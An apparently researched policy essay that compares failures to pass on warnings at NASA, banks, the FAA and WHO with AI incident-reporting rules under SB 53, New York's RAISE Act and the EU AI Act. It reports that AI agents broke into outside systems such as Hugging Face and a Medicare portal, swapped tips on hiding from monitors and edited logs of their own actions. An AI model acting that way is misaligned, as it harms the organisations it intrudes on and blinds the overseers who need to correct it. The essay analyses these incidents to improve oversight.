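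The sociologist Vaughan (2015) calls such failures "structural secrecy" in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her study, first published in 1996, of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. The term describes how specialisation, reporting lines and summaries keep people from knowing about a danger even when nobody means to hide it. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) describes knowledge scattered among separate groups, with a habit of secrecy inside each.

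In about half the cases, the body holding the warning had the power to act on it. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) could have restricted Washington Mutual's lending, the FAA could have grounded the MAX, and China's leaders could have told the public at any time. Legal power can also be too awkward to use. A senior FDIC official explains in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that acting alone against Washington Mutual would have looked like an "act of war" to other regulators. The FDIC expected to need their cooperation afterwards.

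### Dependence on the firm

The subcommittee found signs that reliance on Washington Mutual's fees influenced the OTS. While regulators were drafting guidance on risky mortgages, the OTS resisted stricter limits, citing the bank's own figures on how much business the bank would lose. When one OTS official said that loans made without any check on borrowers' income or assets were unsafe, a senior colleague in the region dismissed him as a "lone ranger".

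WHO depended on governments for access rather than money, and in 2014 its officials feared offending them. But organizations that depended on others did not always stay silent. INPO depended entirely on its members' support and still gave Peach Bottom its worst grade. WHO needed Congo's cooperation in 2026 as much as it had needed Guinea's, and it declared an emergency within two days. The Federal Reserve, which funds itself mainly from interest on the bonds it holds, was nearly as slow with SVB as the OTS had been with Washington Mutual.

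INPO's members all stood to lose from one bad plant, and no rival body competed for them. A savings bank that disliked the OTS could switch to another regulator and take its fees with it. The threat of switching probably explains more than the fees themselves.

### Costs now, proof later

Forcing Washington Mutual to stop its most profitable lending in 2006 would have cost the bank money immediately, while the losses it would have prevented were uncertain and two years away. Grounding the MAX, announcing an outbreak and moving a helicopter route involved the same imbalance. Because it is present in almost every row of the table, it only weakly explains why some people acted and others did not. Foreign regulators, for example, faced much the same imbalance and grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

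The burden of warning people also doesn't explain why some easy warnings were never sent. Marking a helicopter chart, writing to the control rooms of nine reactors, or sending a note to the host of a German wiki would have upset hardly anyone. These cases lacked a person whose job was to send the warning.

The cases differ more clearly in how much proof people required before acting. SVB's supervisors kept gathering evidence for a memorandum that they never delivered, the FAA wanted data linking the second MAX crash to the first, and OpenAI wanted a complete account before it wrote to Australia. Those who acted early did so on partial evidence. United warned its crews after one near miss, the FAA issued its first MAX directive before it had finished its analysis, and Hugging Face told users to change their access tokens without knowing whose AI had broken in. Correia and colleagues' comparison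 of strict and lenient bank examiners fits this pattern, since both groups had much the same information.

In *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*, Thorson (2010), the Treasury's inspector general, drew on 18 reviews of failed institutions and said that regulators had frequently seen early signs of trouble without taking strong enough action in time. According to the Federal Reserve's SVB report, a 2011 review of 35 small banks that had failed since 2009 reached a similar conclusion about many of their examiners. Both inquiries covered only institutions that failed.

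Waiting for proof is sometimes right. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an intelligence analyst who must choose between alerting a superior and waiting to learn more, with Pearl Harbor as the example: see how the model ties the choice to the speed of the crisis. A much simpler version shows why speed matters. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, h the chance that a real danger strikes during the wait, and q the chance that waiting exposes a false alarm. L is the loss if harm strikes, and C is the cost of acting. Waiting saves C if the alarm is false and new evidence shows it. It costs L if the danger is real and strikes first. If the official would have to pay C after the harm anyway, acting now is better when

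p × h × L > (1 − p) × q × C

Suppose a warning has a 30% chance of being right, and waiting has a 50% chance of exposing a false alarm. If a real danger has a 10% chance of striking during the wait, an official should act now only if the loss would be more than about 12 times the cost of acting. If that chance is 50%, a loss 2.3 times the cost is enough. In Wuhan the outbreak was growing so fast that waiting was plainly wrong. SVB's supervisors seem to have assumed that a run was unlikely while they waited. That chance had been small for most of 2022, but it can jump overnight when depositors can all leave at once.

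### When nothing bad happens

Vaughan's other idea, the "normalization of deviance", helps explain why people demand more proof as time passes. O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, kept showing damage. Engineers diagnosed and fixed each problem, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. When engineers worried about cold weather before Challenger's last launch, they lacked the data to persuade managers. Vaughan rejects the popular story that managers knowingly overrode safety to meet a schedule, according to The Field Guide's *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

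At Washington Mutual, examiners made fewer serious criticisms while borrowers were still paying, even though the faults remained. At Reagan National, controllers handled growing traffic with what Homendy called a "make it work" mindset. In 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they assigned one controller to both planes and helicopters. One controller was handling both on the night of the collision, although enough staff were on duty to split the work.

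The idea also fits the surgeons who had grown used to jammed staplers and the FDA officials who called the malfunctions well known. It does not explain the MAX or COVID-19, where officials faced a danger that was weeks old.

### Alarms that do damage

It was reasonable to fear that publicity could itself cause harm. Depositors may run from a bank, and other governments may close their borders to a country that reports an outbreak.

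However, regulators who keep a bank's problems secret to avoid a run can still act on them. The OTS could have privately imposed firm limits in 2006, whatever the risk of a run in 2008. The argument also doesn't apply to the helicopter route, the reactor valve or the Medicare portal, where the people who needed the warning could have used it without hurting anyone. The stapler case is similar, though a manufacturer would have lost some sales.

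### Outside pressure

The actions of outsiders explain when the public learned of a danger better than they explain when the danger ended. Journalists, inquiries, leaks or victims made most of the warnings in the table public. Officials then sometimes acted within a day, as the FDA did on staplers and Chinese laboratories did on the genome.

Other disclosures achieved little or came too late. Médecins Sans Frontières spoke publicly for months in 2014 without persuading WHO to act, and press reports about Washington Mutual in 2008 gave depositors a reason to leave after the bad loans had been made. Hard evidence, like the documents leaked in China, worked better than opinion, especially when someone with legal power was ready to use it, as at Peach Bottom.

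### Where secrecy helped

By 1996, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had, by its own account, received more than 338,000 reports without revealing any reporter's identity. It had issued more than 2,500 alerts, about one for every 135 reports. Pilots would have sent far fewer reports if the FAA had been able to see their names.

NASA's scheme gets information to pilots and airlines, and INPO's gets it to the chief executives of other nuclear companies, so both reach people who can use it. American bank supervision usually conceals both the bank's name and the problem. Before 2008 the OTS withheld loan files even from the FDIC, which would have had to pay if a bank failed.

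The two successful schemes were also backed by a regulator that could ground aircraft or close plants. That backing mattered at Peach Bottom, where private criticism alone had failed for more than two years. It was missing in practice at Reagan National, because the FAA would have had to act against its own route.

Some private warnings needed no regulator at all, like the one that led a helicopter operator near the airport to change its procedures.

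### Who needed to know

The cases differ in how many people had to receive the warning before it could do any good.

| Who needed to know at first | Cases | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own leaders, under pressure if necessary | Washington Mutual, SVB, Peach Bottom, Hugging Face, Medicare portal | Stop the lending, raise capital, replace managers, pause the tests, close the hole |
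| A known group of professionals | Flight 514, Reagan National, 737 MAX, staplers, Three Mile Island, German wiki | Change how they fly, operate, run a reactor or block posts |
| The general public | SARS, Ebola, COVID-19 | Avoid infection |

Only the outbreaks needed a general public alarm from the start. In the other 11 cases, an order or a targeted notice could have removed most of the danger if someone had sent it early and followed up. A notice to every surgeon would be public in practice, but it would still be far cheaper than warning every patient.

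A case can move down the table over time. In 2005 only Washington Mutual's board needed to hear from its examiners. By the summer of 2008 private action had failed and large depositors had money at risk, but warning them would have set off the run. After agents broke into Hugging Face, its users had to replace their tokens. A pause in testing at OpenAI a week earlier would have prevented this. Supervisors gave SVB deadlines for fixing individual faults, but no one holding a warning in the table appears to have set a date for ending their reliance on private action and telling someone else.

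## Rules for private reporting of AI misalignment incidents, measured against the cases

California has required AI developers to report some incidents to the state since January 2026. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027, and in August 2026 the European Union gained the power to enforce its own reporting rule. As in bank supervision, developers report to an agency, which normally keeps the reports confidential. Even so, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.

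### California

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public database of AI laws, there are four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or is injured.
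2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The first three kinds require harm, and the fourth requires evidence of a catastrophic risk.

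The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Normally every three months, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

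All of these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't have to. From 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined incidents. Few companies train models this large, so the office will have to remove a lot of detail to hide which one had an incident. NASA's anonymised aviation reports keep the account of what went wrong, which other pilots need.

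### New York and Illinois

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents in the same words as California's law, so neither covers a kind of event that California's omits. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

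New York's reports will also go to a different kind of recipient, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. This state agency supervises banks and insurers, and it closed Signature Bank two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It is used to examining firms and reading their confidential files. But it also comes from the tradition of supervision that left depositors uninformed, so the state will need to decide early when the office should warn the public.

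Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's legislature considered requiring audits in SB 53 but dropped the requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the law for leaving California to enforce it through media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The incidents of 2026 support this criticism, since journalists and researchers exposed the German wiki before any regulator did.

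### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires their providers to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

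A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, turns "undue delay" into numbers. After learning that its model was involved, a company must send a first report within:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by the model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

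The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither the Act nor the code creates a general duty to publish incident reports, and officials who receive them must protect trade secrets. Some information also reaches advisers. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on technological developments, including incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

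The main weakness is the Act's definition of a model. A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the two models behind them was unreleased. The code asks companies to track incidents throughout a model's life, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law beyond its definitions. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

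Lawyers in the first enforcement cases also dispute whether the Act covers testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked into outside organisations. If the companies successfully argue that testing lies outside the Act, the AI Office will lose its legal claim to reports about the systems that caused most of the trouble in 2026.

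### What Washington receives

No federal law requires a developer to report a misalignment incident, but federal officials get information in other ways. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials can use that access to test a model, but they do not necessarily learn what the company's agents did during training. According to CBS News, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents.

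Federal agencies disclose very little of what they learn about AI companies. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A trade commission investigation normally stays confidential until the agency brings a case or closes the investigation. Federal agencies may therefore know a good deal about some companies, but no rule requires them to warn anyone, and outsiders don't get even a yearly count of incidents as limited as the one California plans.

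Other governments are not much further ahead. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Which incidents the rules would catch

A California official said in August that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar view in July by examining each element of the fourth kind of incident. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had used every available means to finish the task. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so it was arguably not "designed to elicit" an attack on a real company. The hardest element to prove was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the breach had injured nobody and cost little money.

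A month later, the outside investigators at OpenAI reported that some agents had edited the records of their own actions, which makes the deception easier to show. But OpenAI needed an investigation to find that out, and under SB 53 the developer must decide whether an incident qualifies before reporting it. Arnold and Llerena object that this is circular, because incident reports are supposed to provide the information needed to decide.

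In August, OpenAI proposed that California extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The incidents it had in mind were "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, goes further, calling for mandatory reporting of near misses.

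The table applies these triggers to five events at OpenAI. The answers follow the plain meaning of each trigger, and a lawyer could contest several of them.

| Event | SB 53 now | EU rule, if it covers unreleased models | OpenAI's proposal | Near-miss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May: staff see agents using an unauthorized message board | Probably not | No | No | Yes |
| May–June: agents post on the German wiki | Arguable, since they swapped tips on hiding from monitors | Arguable (OpenAI filed a report) | No, since anyone could edit the wiki | Yes |
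| June: an agent enters the Medicare portal | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| July: agents knock out internal software | No | No | No | Only if staff understood it |
| July: agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's proposal would have covered both intrusions but neither of the internal warnings that came before the Hugging Face breach. It applies only to harm that could reach a third party, and by the time such harm is possible, it is often too late for a useful warning. Before the accidents at Three Mile Island and on the approach to Dulles, the warnings that could have saved the plant and the aircraft were near misses that hurt nobody.

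The July outage is a harder case for reporting rules because OpenAI's security staff took it for an ordinary fault, and a company cannot report a warning sign it has not recognized. The monitoring that OpenAI offered to accept would therefore help more in that case than a wider definition of incidents.

Shorter deadlines would also have helped less than one might expect. OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August and emailed Australia on 9 September, San Francisco time. If the incident had counted under all the laws, and New York's had been in force, the company would have had to report it by 15 August in New York, 17 August in the EU and 27 August in California. That would have been about two to three and a half weeks sooner. But the agent had entered the portal on 18 June, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the first 55 days. The 24-hour deadline in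 the International Health Regulations has the same flaw.

Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its agent entered. OpenAI could have reported the Medicare intrusion on time under either law, to an agency in Sacramento or Brussels, and still left Services Australia with an unpatched vulnerability. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face's chief executive asked on 3 August for a law requiring AI firms to disclose hacks by their agents. A duty to notify the victim would be easy to meet, since it usually means sending one message, and it would have helped in all three of OpenAI's main cases.

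### What the recipients can do

California's reports arrive through a portal that belongs to the state's cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The centre is part of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office must review what developers send, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or order changes. The attorney general can seek civil penalties when a company breaks the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences a report will have once the office receives it.

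The AI Office is in a much better position. It can demand documents, test models itself, restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the provider. It has begun demanding documents. According to Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents about their agents' intrusions, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover external evaluation and monitoring as well as security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. This is promising, because Washington Mutual's regulator had similar powers but accepted the bank's word year after year.

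Arnold and Llerena want American agencies to have investigative powers too, along with authority to write detailed rules. They list what officials would have needed to know about the Hugging Face breach, such as how hard it was to escape the test environment, what incentives the agents had, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A "short and plain statement" would include almost none of this. The crucial question was whether similar incidents had happened before, and OpenAI partly answered it nearly six weeks after the breach became public.

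GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. The EU does not require them, and the investigators OpenAI invited had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. GovAI also asks lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve. SB 53 requires companies to keep for five years any information they redact from their published safety documents, but it has no such rule for incident logs. If a company deletes its agents' transcripts before an inspector arrives, the inspector can do little more than interview staff.

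### Sharing with those who can act

State laws are poorly suited to getting a warning to the officials who can act on it. California may send reports to federal agencies, but some states restrict the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments. This puzzles Arnold and Llerena, who think the assessments are considerably less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They expect the federal government to take the lead when an AI system threatens national security, because states often lack the expertise and the political standing. If they are right, the officials who receive the reports will not be the ones who make the decisions, as happened when the FDIC had to ask the OTS for permission to look at Washington Mutual's loans.

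Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that protect it. Australia learned of the intrusion into its own portal from OpenAI's email. Such an agreement would have given it a second way to find out, but only if OpenAI had reported the intrusion to the EU.

Developers also need to hear from one another. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about flaws that could compromise a system's safety or security, attempts by outsiders to access or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. An agent that acts against its own developer's wishes doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, and the institute could not tell how the companies were using the agreement. As United Airlines did in 1974, each company can fix its own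 problem promptly while the others run the same risk.

Arnold and Llerena would also let the government warn the public and vulnerable companies directly, a power the laws most conspicuously lack. The AI Office can act against a provider, but nobody there or in Sacramento has the job of notifying those who need a warning, such as a German wiki moderator or a health agency in Canberra.

### Lessons from nine industries

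Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that reporting systems rarely aim both to learn from incidents and to hold someone responsible for them. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. A government that wants both learning and accountability may need two systems.

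The strongest argument against simply adding near misses to SB 53 is that developers would be reporting them under the same law that can penalise them, and outsiders may never discover a near miss. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed protection from liability, along with a kind of bond that developers would pay in advance and recover as they took part in good faith.

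Such a promise could be limited in the way NASA's scheme limits pilots' protection. An AI company would be protected from fines for a near miss it reports within days, but not from claims by people its agents have harmed.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from more than one group. In a study of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, air traffic staff filed only 7% of the reports in the FAA's database, but they added detail to another 7% that others had filed. Having several kinds of witness matters even more for AI incidents than for bird strikes. The wiki's moderator noticed strange posts in June, the same month that someone on OpenAI's network was visiting the site, and neither side learned what the other knew. SB 53 already lets any member of the public report an incident through California's portal. But the moderator could not have known for certain whose agents were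 involved, which is why GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.

A near-miss rule could also produce too many reports. An office that received every case of a model cheating on a test would be overwhelmed, as the FDA's device reviewers were in the 1990s. Arnold and Llerena propose short reports for a wide range of events and detailed ones for a narrow range. Where a fast report would interfere with the repair, they would accept a simple notice at first and a full account later. That would have suited the Medicare case, in which OpenAI waited four weeks because it wanted to send a complete account.

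Their trigger would be less reliable. They want companies to report what is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including unexpected events. But OpenAI's staff did not find the July outage surprising enough to stop the tests, and FAA reviewers saw nothing unusual in 874 risky encounters near Washington. A measurable trigger would leave less to the company's judgement. For example, a rule could require a report whenever an agent reaches a computer or network its operators have not opened to it.

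Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more patient view in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. They argue that AI changes so fast that governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and allowing serious harm if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by generating evidence, since it trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives officials a way to check them. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California must still make sure companies report enough about serious incidents and must build its capacity to assess them. They know the law well, and some have close ties to the parties, as one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another now works at Anthropic.

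The older cases support only half of the argument for "trust but verify." Collecting evidence is worthwhile, but Washington Mutual's examiners generated plenty of it over five years without a timely public alarm. "Trust but verify" depends on verification, which California's legislature weakened in SB 53.

### A public verdict on private evidence

METR's staff read Anthropic's confidential files and then published their opinion of them, which bank supervisors never do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research and does not investigate an incident, but the same procedure could work for incidents.

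According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. They concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

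Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a conclusion depended heavily on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

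A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows the benefit most clearly. In August, Anthropic published one version of a risk report and showed METR a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

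METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't prove that METR prompted the disclosure, which the company may have been preparing anyway. But without METR, nobody outside the company could have noticed that the private report was less reassuring than the public one.

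METR has also shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that emerged later.

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would have gained a lot from an outsider with this much freedom, who could have announced in 2022 that the bank's published accounts made its cash planning look better than it was and that the supporting files were confidential. The arrangement avoids one weakness of publishing ratings, because the evaluator can explain its verdict in words and point out where its reasons rest on redacted material.

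Readers still have to trust the evaluator, because nobody outside can check most of the evidence, and the FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX shows how a careful analysis can hide one bad assumption. Anthropic also let METR in by choice and could decline next time. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but thinks Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A law could remove most of the dependence on a company's consent by giving an approved evaluator the right to enter after an incident and to publish a conclusion.

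### What confidentiality protects

Some of the secrecy in these laws is justified because a prompt incident report may describe a security hole that the victim has not closed yet. Publishing OpenAI's email to Australia on the day it arrived would have encouraged other hackers to attack the Medicare portal. That reason no longer applies once the hole is fixed, usually within days or weeks, but SB 53's exemption from the records law has no end date.

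Trade secrets matter more here than they did for makers of surgical staplers. A log of an agent's behaviour can show how a company trains its models, and a rival could use that to build a more capable one sooner. If the worry is that AI is advancing too fast to control, keeping such details private serves the public as well as the company. That justifies redacting the training method, but not hiding that an agent escaped, what it reached, or whether the developer has stopped it. A company can also still share the logs with a trustworthy evaluator. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, and limits the most sensitive details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them only by codename.

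The need to encourage candour is the best argument for keeping reports of near misses private. A company that volunteers an account of a close call helps others to its own disadvantage, and Arnold and Llerena point out that firms which disclose voluntarily already attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They also warn that if a risk assessment triggers a duty to report, companies will have a reason to do fewer or worse assessments, unless the law sets a minimum standard for them. The argument from candour is weak for intrusions, because when an agent has broken into somebody else's computers, the victim has a claim to know and the developer's comfort should count for little.

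### How AI differs from the older cases

Older regulators could see the danger for themselves. Bank examiners could read the loan files, the FAA had radar, and the NRC stationed inspectors at reactors. In AI the developer holds nearly all the logs, so an official who reads an incident report usually has nothing to compare it with. Outsiders see something only when an agent leaves the company's systems, as Hugging Face and the wiki's moderator did, and even then they may not know whose agent it is. Agents, unlike loans, can also tamper with the evidence, as some of OpenAI's did. A duty to preserve logs, and a right for someone other than the developer to read them, are therefore more important than they were in banking.

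The most capable models are also often ones the public has never used. The 737 MAX was in airline service, so pilots' unions could question Boeing about it, and surgeons who used staplers could compare their experiences. Developers run their newest models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between these and public models to grow. California's quarterly summaries are the only part of SB 53 that regularly covers internal models, and they report whatever assessments the company has chosen to do.

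In one respect, private action should work better for AI than it did elsewhere. A developer can, within hours, withdraw or change a model that runs on its own computers for every user at once, whereas airlines needed months of work on each MAX fleet and hospitals had thousands of staplers in stock. If the developer does this, there may be no danger left to warn the public about. But a developer cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download, so a warning about such a model has to be public from the start.

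AI models also change within months. The helicopter route at Reagan National hardly changed in almost 40 years, so controllers' 2013 warning about it was still accurate in 2025. A warning about an AI model loses value much faster, because the developer may have replaced the model, or trained its successor in the same way and passed on the fault. Quick publication therefore matters more in AI than in aviation. Publishing details after a delay would also harm an AI developer less than it would harm a bank, since a training method that rivals would pay for today may be of little use to them in a year. A rule could therefore require a short public notice within weeks and the redacted details a year later. Under SB 53 as it stands, an incident that California reviews in January 2027, just after its first yearly report, will not appear in anonymous form until 2028, by which time the developer will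 probably have moved on to another model.
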